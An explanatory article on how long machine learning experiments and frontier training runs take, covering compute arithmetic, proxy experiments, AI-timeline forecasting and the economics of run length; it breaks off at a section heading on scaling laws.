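# Experiment turnaround times and iteration cycles in machine learning research

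## The machine learning research loop and why its length matters

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which of two designs will work better, so they mostly build both and measure them. A research loop is one pass through that process, from an idea to code, a training run, a measurement and a decision about what to try next. Its turnaround time is the elapsed time from deciding on an experiment to having the result, including any wait for hardware and the analysis afterwards. This can be minutes or months, depending on the experiment.

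The length of the research loop matters to anyone who manages a research team. It also matters to AI forecasters, because some of them expect AI systems to take over AI research, and part of the case for expecting this soon rests on how quickly a machine learning experiment shows whether an idea works.

### What happens in a training run

Most of the experiments discussed here concern language models, which are programs that predict text. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few million to more than a trillion of them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens of general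 text. In post-training, developers train the same model further, usually on much less data, so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation or works through problems step by step.

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss on held-out text, which developers keep out of the training data. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p in nats, or −log₂ p in bits, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so this model would have a perplexity of 8. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

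Researchers count the computing in a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model or doubling the data therefore costs the same. A model with one billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens needs roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP; one with three billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10²³, several hundred times as much.

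A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the initial parameter values and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses.

### One pass through the loop

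Few developers describe their experiments in enough detail for a reader to follow one from start to finish. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds openly available models, did so in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook documents the making of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. One of the team's decisions was about the optimizer, the rule that turns the errors in each batch of text into changes to the parameters.

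The idea came from outside the project. Nearly all developers used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately according to that parameter's recent history. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of parameters as a single object. It splits the accumulated update into directions and magnitudes, then discards the magnitudes, so that the model moves equally far in every direction the update contains. The mechanism was plausible, but only a test could show whether it would help SmolLM3.

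Next, someone has to implement the new rule in the training software without changing anything else, and check that it runs correctly across many chips. Hugging Face advises changing one variable per test run, or ablation, because a team that changes two and sees an improvement can't tell which change caused it. This advice is hard to follow when comparing optimizers, because settings that suit AdamW may not suit Muon. A fair comparison needs a separate hyperparameter search for each, so one experiment becomes many.

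The jobs then wait for chips. The SmolLM3 team ran its pretraining ablations on 192 GPUs, the parallel processors used for nearly all such training. If each job takes an eight-GPU machine, 24 can run at once, and on a shared cluster any further job has to queue.

Training is usually the longest wait. The team's standard test was to train a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The optimizer comparison used 100 billion tokens, which at the same speed would take almost three and a half days on the same hardware. Researchers can sometimes stop a run early. When the same team tried four learning rates on its small model, the loss at the highest setting shot up almost immediately and never recovered, so there was no reason to let that run finish.

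Evaluation starts with the loss, which takes little compute to measure and is fairly precise but can be misleading. Text from Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it reaches a lower loss without being more capable. Losses also can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Hugging Face therefore also scored its test models on sets of questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. It used only 1,000 questions from each large set, which added some noise but gave faster results.

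The loop ends with a decision. On the one-billion-parameter model, Muon beat AdamW once tuned, but it was sensitive to the learning rate and its training sometimes diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. Divergence became more frequent at three billion parameters, so the team kept AdamW. The team later found a bug in how its software split the model across chips and suspected, but never confirmed, that the bug had caused some of the trouble at the larger size. The decision was sensible but left a question about Muon unresolved, as is common in such loops.

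### Why a short loop is worth having

Each loop builds on the results of earlier ones. The SmolLM3 team worked through at least five changes to the model's design this way, adding each change that passed its test to the baseline for the next. Five consecutive tests of a day and a half each take more than a week of training time. At a month each, they would take five months, longer than the roughly three months the team had for the whole project. Extra chips let a team try more alternatives at each step, but they do much less to shorten the whole sequence unless they make individual runs faster.

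Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, recommends starting from a simple configuration, improving it in increments, and adopting a change only on strong evidence. Gathering strong evidence slows iteration, because it takes longer runs and more of them. Hugging Face describes the same tension when it says test runs should be both fast and reliable, and it names iteration speed as what consistently sets successful training teams apart. In its view, a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, and nobody has measured it in a controlled way. Teams that iterate quickly also tend to have more chips and better software, which may account for some of their success.

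Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (code, infrastructure and supervising training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea). Anthropic writes that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In its account, the pace of this cycle depends mainly on how fast experiments run and how many can run at once.

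### Proxy experiments and frontier runs

No developer could afford to test every idea at full size, so researchers rely on proxy experiments, which are small, cheap runs whose results guide a large one. A team can keep the intended model and shorten its training, or it can shrink the model. The SmolLM3 team trained its full three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than one percent of the final amount. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and its developers ran some of their tests on a model with three billion.

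At the other end stands the frontier run, the training of a leading developer's largest or most capable model. SmolLM3 was far below that level, and its main run still occupied 384 GPUs for 30 days. The distance between the two kinds of run is easiest to see in a few examples:

| Run | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest | 8 H100s | 10 minutes at most |
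| Language model with 4 million parameters | 1 GPU | under an hour |
| SmolLM3 team's standard test, 1 billion parameters | 8 H100s | about a day and a half |
| SmolLM3 main run, 3 billion parameters | 384 GPUs | 30 days |

The contest entry is a pure case of fast feedback. Participants competed to reach the lowest loss on a fixed collection of web text, with a model and training code that together fit in 16 megabytes (OpenAI, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, 2026). More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions. The four-million-parameter model comes from *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), in which Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that models of this size can support useful conclusions about much larger ones, as long as researchers tune them far more thoroughly than usual.

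Each proxy experiment uses little compute, but together they add up. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations, which, together with debugging and a restart of the main run after a trillion tokens, used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Lourie and colleagues describe experiments, rather than the final training run, as the main expense in developing a model.

Small experiments are worth running because researchers expect the results to carry over to larger models. According to Hugging Face, a change that hurts a small model can safely be discarded, but one that helps should be tested with longer training on a model closer to the final one before anyone relies on it.

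### Feedback and the cost of training a capable AI

Ajeya Cotra's *draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as the biological anchors report, brought the time feedback takes into AI forecasting. The report estimates when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and other biological quantities as reference points, and then estimates when somebody could afford that computation.

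Even for a brain-sized model, the compute needed for training depends on how much experience each lesson requires. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning how much data a model must process, on average, to determine with a given confidence whether a small change to it improved or worsened its performance. A model predicting text gets feedback with the next token, while a model running a company may wait years for results that also partly reflect luck. Cotra listed several things that lengthen the horizon, including rare or noisy signals of success, delayed consequences, and rare but important situations. If a lesson takes an hour of activity instead of a second, a model that needs the same number of lessons needs 3,600 times as much activity. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) gives the example that developers can have a model predict a billion tokens, but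 a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours of play.

Effective horizon length is different from the similarly named task time horizon, a later measure of what a finished AI can do. The task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. It has grown faster than Cotra expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra recalled a median forecast of 24 hours for software tasks by the end of 2026, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year, had already reached about 12. According to Anthropic, the model that followed, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the available tests could measure.

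The report's headline date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, but later data pointed to about 200 percent. Alexander also thought that the choice between short and long horizons had mattered less to the date than critics supposed, because the calculation spans about twelve orders of magnitude and the high and low cases roughly cancel. Even if the horizon has little effect on that average, it still matters a great deal to which kinds of work AI systems can learn with little computation, and therefore early.

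Within two years of her report, Cotra had come to think that automating most of machine learning research and engineering could be transformative by itself, and that short tasks might be enough to train a system to do it. The argument is that most machine learning experiments are short and give a numerical result, and that what researchers learn from small models largely carries over to big ones. On this view, an AI trained on short tasks with quick feedback could do the research without expensive practice on projects that last for months. It would then speed up the development of more capable systems, including ones that can handle long projects.

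Each step could fail. The most important decisions may depend on frontier runs, which take months and which nobody repeats. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, as Muon's results at two sizes hint, and random differences between seeds may hide the modest gains that most new ideas offer. A single result may also settle little. Lourie and colleagues point out that the field took years to agree on where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model in a steady range.

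An AI that has ideas and writes code in minutes still needs chips to test those ideas. It also needs research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and which results to trust, and it may get feedback on that skill only after many loops. Anthropic counts taste among the advantages people still have, but suggests that AI systems may acquire it too, later than other abilities. Turnaround time, measured in hours, also differs from effective horizon length, which measures how much data a model has to process. An AI that waits a month for a training run to finish may process very little data in the meantime.

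## How long a training experiment takes

Since 6 × N × D gives the number of operations in a training run, dividing it by the speed of the hardware gives an estimate of how long the run will take:

training time ≈ 6 × N × D ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

*It's All Training* (2026), a study of synthetic training text, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs reach only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment during pretraining, runs on chips of the same generation sustained 382 to 415 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or about 40 percent of the peak. For a well-tuned run, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per H100 is therefore a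 reasonable round figure.

### From model size to hours

Take a model with 150 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. It trains on 3 billion tokens, so the run needs 6 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10⁹) = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 completes that in 6,750 seconds, a little under two hours. The same calculation for larger models, always at 20 tokens per parameter, gives the following ladder:

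| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | For example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 | 2 hours on 1 chip |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | 10 hours on 8 chips |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 | 5 days on 64 chips |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 830,000 | 34 days on 1,024 chips |
| about 900 billion | 18 trillion | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 29 days on 100,000 chips |

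If the data grows in step with the model, doubling the parameters also doubles the tokens, so training compute quadruples. With D = 20N, the compute formula 6ND becomes 120N². Lourie and colleagues rely on this rule when they recommend tuning small models thoroughly, because one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Elapsed time rises much more slowly than compute because teams use more chips for bigger runs.

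Finished models are often trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to serve than a larger one of the same quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained the one with 3.7 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, about 290 times as many as under the 20-token rule.

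For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N in the formula counts only the parameters that a token uses. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion per token. Its pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.5 million H100-hours at the round figure above.

The last row of the ladder is close to the 2026 frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that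 "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

If all that computing ran at pretraining speed, 100,000 H100s could finish it in about a month. Anthropic's actual run times could differ considerably. Chips of the H100's generation perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same FLOP count can take half the time, and newer chips are faster still. A limit on FLOP also doesn't fix the length of a run, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. However, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

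### Published run times

The arithmetic matches real runs fairly well. The table below compares it with measured times from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*; *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training text; and *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models. It also includes SmolLM3's main run for comparison. All the runs used H100 or GH200 chips, which have GPUs of the same generation.

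| Run | Chips | Arithmetic | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinMix, 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 16 | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining, 1.7 billion, 100 billion tokens | 80 | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining, 3 billion, 500 billion tokens | 160 | 39 hours | 40 hours |
| LinMix, 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 32 | 42 hours | 53 hours |
| Gaperon, 8 billion, 4 trillion tokens | 256 | 22 days | 27 days |
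| Gaperon, 24 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 256 | 33 days | 34 days |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion, 11 trillion tokens | 384 | 15 days | 30 days |

The measured time is always longer, by a few percent to a factor of two. Most of this variation comes from utilisation. The LinMix team used its training software with default settings and no special optimisation. Utilisation can be even lower with older chips and complicated models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21 percent of peak for pretraining on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and 8 percent for a later stage.

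The formula fails in another way for very small models. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million parameters on 32 tokens per parameter, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Even an A100 should finish that in under a minute, yet the published figure is "under an hour". That is a loose upper limit, but a model this small can't keep a large chip busy, and loading the software and evaluating the result may take longer than the training. By 30 million parameters the gap has mostly closed. LinMix used 0.2 GPU-hours per run at that size, or 12 minutes, compared with the 7 or 8 minutes the formula gives.

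Many experiments don't involve pretraining. In *FlowEdit* (2026), fine-tuning a model of three or four billion parameters for 2,000 steps took about 15 hours on one or two H100s. Each configuration needed three runs with different seeds, which would take about 15 hours in parallel, given enough chips, or almost two days one after another.

The later stages of training large models also take a larger share of the time than of the computing. Pretraining EngGPT2 took about 23 days and 235,000 GPU-hours. Post-training used 4,000 GPU-hours, under 2 percent of the total, but took around 10 days, about a quarter of the time for all stages.

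### Delays outside the training run

In 2024, engineers at Meta described their efforts to shorten the delay between submitting a training job and the first data entering the model, which they call time to first batch. This delay includes checking the configuration, preparing the data and queueing for hardware. They cut it by up to 40 percent, largely by switching to a version of Python that loads each piece of code only when a program needs it. They also found that some jobs spent up to a tenth of their execution time formatting data for display. Ten minutes of start-up doubles the length of a ten-minute experiment but hardly matters to a month-long run. Start-up time matters even more in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and for AI agents whose experiments last five minutes.

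Researchers rarely publish queueing times. The K2 Team shared its cluster with other users, under a scheduler that decided which jobs ran first and which could interrupt others. Its published timeline leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team was preparing data, running ablations or waiting in the queue. Published durations like these cover only training time, so they understate turnaround time.

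Preparing the data can itself take days. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a project on a workstation with four GPUs, took three to five days to generate the training data for each size of model. *It's All Training* used 10,804 of its 16,044 GPU-hours to generate text, more than twice as many as it used for training.

Crashes and bad runs add to training time. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the developers estimated that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. A bug in the code that split the model across chips wasted some of the team's early tuning runs. The course chapter *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses OPT-175B to explain why a 33-day run needs precautions that a three-minute run doesn't. The chapter recommends two short tests before any long job. A smoke run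 puts a few samples through the whole pipeline to check that the parts connect. A canary run then uses the real data and settings for a short time to check that the loss falls.

A training run can also fail without any hardware fault, when the loss suddenly jumps. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, about every 250 steps, so that an ordinary restart lost little work. During pretraining of its largest model, it had to go back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, just under 1 percent of the whole run. At one point the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier one got training past the problem.

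Evaluation is usually quick compared with training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, generating a model's answers to one benchmark took 10 to 30 seconds. Evaluation took 71 GPU-hours in *It's All Training*, less than half a percent of the total, and about 7 percent in *LinMix*. More detailed measurement takes longer. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) tracked internal metrics of small models throughout training, and computing them took 12 to 14 percent of each run's time. Tests of long tasks are slower still, because the model has to carry out the tasks before anyone can score them.

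Projects also include runs that never appear in the paper. The LinMix team estimated that its whole project used 51,000 GPU-hours, a third of them outside the reported experiments, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, lists 9,500 GPU-hours of preliminary investigations on top of 32,000 for the main experiments. None of these projects published how long people spent reading results and deciding what to do next, so that time can only be guessed.

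### What more chips can shorten

Extra chips help most when a team has many independent runs. The Muon study included 145 small runs, which used about 253 GPU-hours of training in total, or less than two hours each on average. On one chip, they would have taken more than ten days. The researchers used rented machines with four chips each and finished in 73 hours, although no single run was faster.

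Speeding up a single run is harder. Each training step processes one batch of text, starting from the parameters that the previous step adjusted, so the steps have to run one after another. More chips can share the work within each step, but they have to exchange results before the next one begins, and the time this takes eventually cancels the gain. The three-billion-parameter run in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took 254,313 steps of about 0.56 seconds each on 160 chips. Doubling the number of chips would at best have halved the time per step, and would probably have reduced it by somewhat less.

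A larger batch lets more chips work at once and reduces the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. The K2 Team had planned batches of 67 million tokens for its largest model. It used small models to compare scaled-down versions of that batch size with batches half as large. The smaller batches lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. Validation loss improved by at most 1.1 percent, and was very slightly worse in one of the three comparisons. On this modest evidence, the team halved its planned batch size, which doubled the number of steps needed for the same amount of text.

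The run that finishes soonest may waste computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calculates a run's hardware time by dividing the model's FLOP by utilisation and by goodput, the share of running time that produces progress the run keeps. Among the designs tested, the slowest in elapsed time reduced loss the most for a given number of FLOP. A team with a deadline could therefore reasonably choose a different design from a team with a fixed number of FLOP.

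Extra chips speed up reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, less than they speed up pretraining. In pretraining the text already exists, so the model can process every position in a passage at once. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write its own attempts at a task. A program or another model then scores them, and the training software makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before. At 100 tokens a second, a 30,000-token attempt takes five minutes. A thousand updates that each wait for such attempts take about three and a half days, even if thousands of attempts run in parallel. If the task involves running software or searching the web, the model waits for that too. Developers can start new attempts before an update has finished, but then the model learns from attempts that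 a slightly older version of it wrote.

Generation also made reinforcement learning the most compute-intensive part of *Safety Mid-Training*, because every step needed several answers to each prompt. The length of a run is also hard to predict, because models often write more as they improve. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), nearly all the methods compared made the same number of updates with the same number of attempts, but their running times differed substantially, partly because some models had learned to give longer answers. One run took 28.5 hours.

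Sometimes a team can run more of the work in parallel. For its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the K2 Team trained five separate copies with reinforcement learning, each on one group of skills such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged them in a few minutes. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, the time the slowest copy needed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, took another 8.6 days. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team got better results by starting the coding stage from a copy already trained on mathematics, so those two stages had to run in sequence. Post-training that model took 14.1 days, slightly longer than for the largest model, although the recipes differed and the smaller model probably had fewer chips.

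## What limits the length of frontier training runs

A developer with working chips and enough text can keep training a model indefinitely, and the loss will usually keep falling, though more and more slowly. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months is economic, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish with a stronger model on the same day.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, made this argument half-jokingly in 1999 in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computer should start immediately, but a longer one finishes sooner if the researcher waits to buy a faster one. For a 41-month job, the best plan is to wait a year,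 buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months ahead of someone who started immediately.

### When to start a run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, applied the same reasoning to machine learning. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for chips and must have a model ready by a fixed date. It wants to maximise effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Let the effective compute that the budget buys per day of training grow at a continuous rate g per year. A yearly improvement by a factor r corresponds to g = ln r, and the rates for chips and algorithms add.

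A run of L years that ends at the deadline has to start L years earlier, with chips and methods that are only e^(−gL) times as good as those available at the end. Its total is therefore

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run locks in older technology. The derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero at L = 1/g. Up to that length, the gain from training longer exceeds the loss from using older technology, but a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

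In 2022, the performance per dollar of GPUs was doubling about every two and a half years, which gives g = 0.28 and a limit of 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues' best estimate of algorithmic progress was a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, which adds 0.54. The combined rate of 0.82 shortens the limit to 1.22 years, just under 15 months. In a 2025 revision, Epoch AI used yearly progress of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware. These give rates of 1.10 and 0.30 and a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

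With the revised rates, a developer whose deadline is two years away could start now and get 24 months of training at today's efficiency. If it waited 15.4 months and trained for the remaining 8.6, it would get the equivalent of 52 such months. With a deadline one year away, waiting for the best moment would gain 7 percent. A run of half the ideal length still delivers 82 percent of the maximum, and a three-month run delivers about two-thirds. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out very long runs than for predicting how long a developer will actually train.

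### Faster progress means shorter runs

Later estimates of progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of model capability. Comparing that scale with training compute, Epoch AI found that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. The formula turns these rates into the following limits:

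| Algorithms, per year | Hardware, per year | Combined rate g | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 1.32× | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| 3× | 1.35× | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 1.49× | 2.19 | 5.5 months |
| 16× | 1.49× | 3.17 | 3.8 months |
| 60× | 1.49× | 4.49 | 2.7 months |

Because g is a logarithm, a twentyfold difference in the yearly gain, from 3× to 60×, shortens the limit only about threefold. The lower rows probably also exaggerate the effect, because the higher figures include improvements in post-training, while the 3× figure describes pretraining. A developer can apply a better post-training method to a model whose pretraining began months earlier, so expecting one is no reason to delay the run. g should therefore include only improvements that have to be in place when the run begins.

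### Upgrades, deadlines and rented chips

The basic model assumes that the developer keeps the same chips and methods throughout, but clusters can grow during a run. If clusters couldn't grow, rising budgets would be another reason to delay the start. With investment growing as fast as it had before 2022, hardware progress and rising budgets would limit runs to 9.1 months, or 6.5 months with algorithmic progress included. If the developer can spend new money on new chips as it arrives, budget growth no longer affects the limit, and hardware progress alone again limits runs to 3.6 years.

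In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which developers buy more chips mid-run while algorithms also improve, which gave a limit of 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 15 months for a fixed budget because chips added later must use the method chosen at the start. The calculation still uses the old 1.7-fold rate of algorithmic progress. With a threefold rate and the other rates unchanged, the same equation gives 6.7 months.

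A team can also easily change the data or the learning rate during a run, but a new architecture often means starting again. OpenAI kept modifying the design of its program for playing the video game Dota 2 while training it. A new copy, later trained from scratch with the final design, needed only about a fifth as much training.

Few developers have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition still favors runs close to the optimal length. In their account, many laboratories start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive new model in any quarter will come from whichever laboratory chose a length closest to the optimum. Laboratories that train for much longer get overtaken, even if nobody has calculated the optimum. The argument works only where competitors have similar resources, because a developer with ten times as many chips can still train the most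 compute-intensive model with a badly timed run.

The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer that rents could wait until shortly before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous number of chips. This works only as long as adding chips shortens the run. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), also from Epoch AI, calculates that for three-month runs, moving data within and between chips starts to reduce utilisation significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a hundredth of that, so this constraint would not have forced their developer to train for longer.

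### Do developers behave this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), written in a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and students at Harvard, tested the 2022 model against 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months under the estimates of the time.

The reasoning behind the limit had less support. If developers weighed longer training against better chips, they should mostly have used recent ones, but the average run used a GPU that was two and a half years old and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Longer runs also did not use worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year, except in 2016, which had four data points. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, said that progress in hardware and software was too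 hard to predict for researchers to plan around it. New chips also appear only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware.

The post concludes with more than 95 percent confidence that the model doesn't describe how researchers chose the length of their runs. This is convincing for ordinary research but less so for the frontier. The same patterns appeared among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, but even the SmolLM3 team's day-and-a-half test used more compute than that. In the 2025 version of the model, algorithms also account for almost four-fifths of g, so old or unevenly timed chips matter less. Better algorithms are still hard to predict. Sevilla and colleagues accept that progress is irregular, and argue that uncertainty should make developers more reluctant to commit to a long run, so their figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

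### How long frontier runs have become

Among those 95 runs, average length showed no trend over time, though the longest run of each year tended to get longer. Epoch AI's *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) reported an increase. The organisation's 2025 analysis of frontier training runs covered 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that their training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, Epoch AI expected run lengths to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

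Developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, partly by training for longer. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

Extending the trend to the end of 2026 gives frontier runs of about seven months. Developers publish too little to confirm this, and their disclosures suggest that some runs are shorter. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over seven months would occupy only about 14,000 H100s, while the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. With that many chips running at the usual speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take just under four months. This is one outsider's estimate for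 one company, and the largest models may have trained for longer.

It is therefore unclear whether run lengths are still growing at the old rate. The limit may also have changed. If algorithms are improving sixfold a year, the limit would be 5.5 months, and the trend would have reached it in early 2026, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

Competition is another reason to keep runs short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei called a six-week delay in starting the next pretraining run very substantial. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which the formula doesn't include.

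### Learning while the run continues

A developer that trains one frontier model at a time can finish four runs in three years if each takes nine months, or twelve if each takes three. Runs can overlap if there are enough chips, but then the second starts before the developer knows how the first turned out. Long runs therefore slow down what is already the slowest research loop, unless researchers can learn something before a run ends.

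A team can learn a good deal from a frontier training run before it finishes. As in small experiments, a serious bug or an unstable learning rate may show up in the loss within hours. The team can compare the loss curve with a forecast from smaller runs and investigate if the two diverge. It can also take a checkpoint and test it on questions or give it a short round of post-training while the main run continues. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

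Predicting the final result from an unfinished loss curve is harder. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle looks worse than a model that had finished training on the same amount of text. To correct for this, a team can train a copy of the checkpoint and lower the learning rate only for that copy, which takes some extra compute.

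Some settings also give worse results early in a run but better results later. One is a long warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tried to choose the best warmup for runs of 128,000 updates from three shorter runs, observed for between 20,000 and 64,000 updates. Longer observation improved the choice at first, but then the gap between the chosen warmup and the best one stayed in much the same range. For this kind of decision, observing half a run may be hardly more informative than observing a quarter.

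Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was much larger than its predecessors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model had about the same pretraining loss as the much later GPT-5.5. But GPT-4.5 was poorly received. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI could not have learned this from a good loss curve during the run.

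Developers may be avoiding the long wait by releasing several models from one pretraining effort. From the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, Nesov inferred that both companies probably continue pretraining models they have already released and turn later checkpoints into new releases. If so, a single pretraining effort could exceed the nine-month limit and still produce complete models along the way, each with its own post-training and user feedback. Choices made at the start, such as the architecture, would still take the longest to revise.

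## Predicting the training loss of large models from small ones

Teams check on a frontier run using loss forecasts, which usually come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs that describes how loss falls as models get larger and train on more data. A forecast can be wrong if the small runs used unsuitable hyperparameters or if the large run is too far beyond their scale.

### The standard formula

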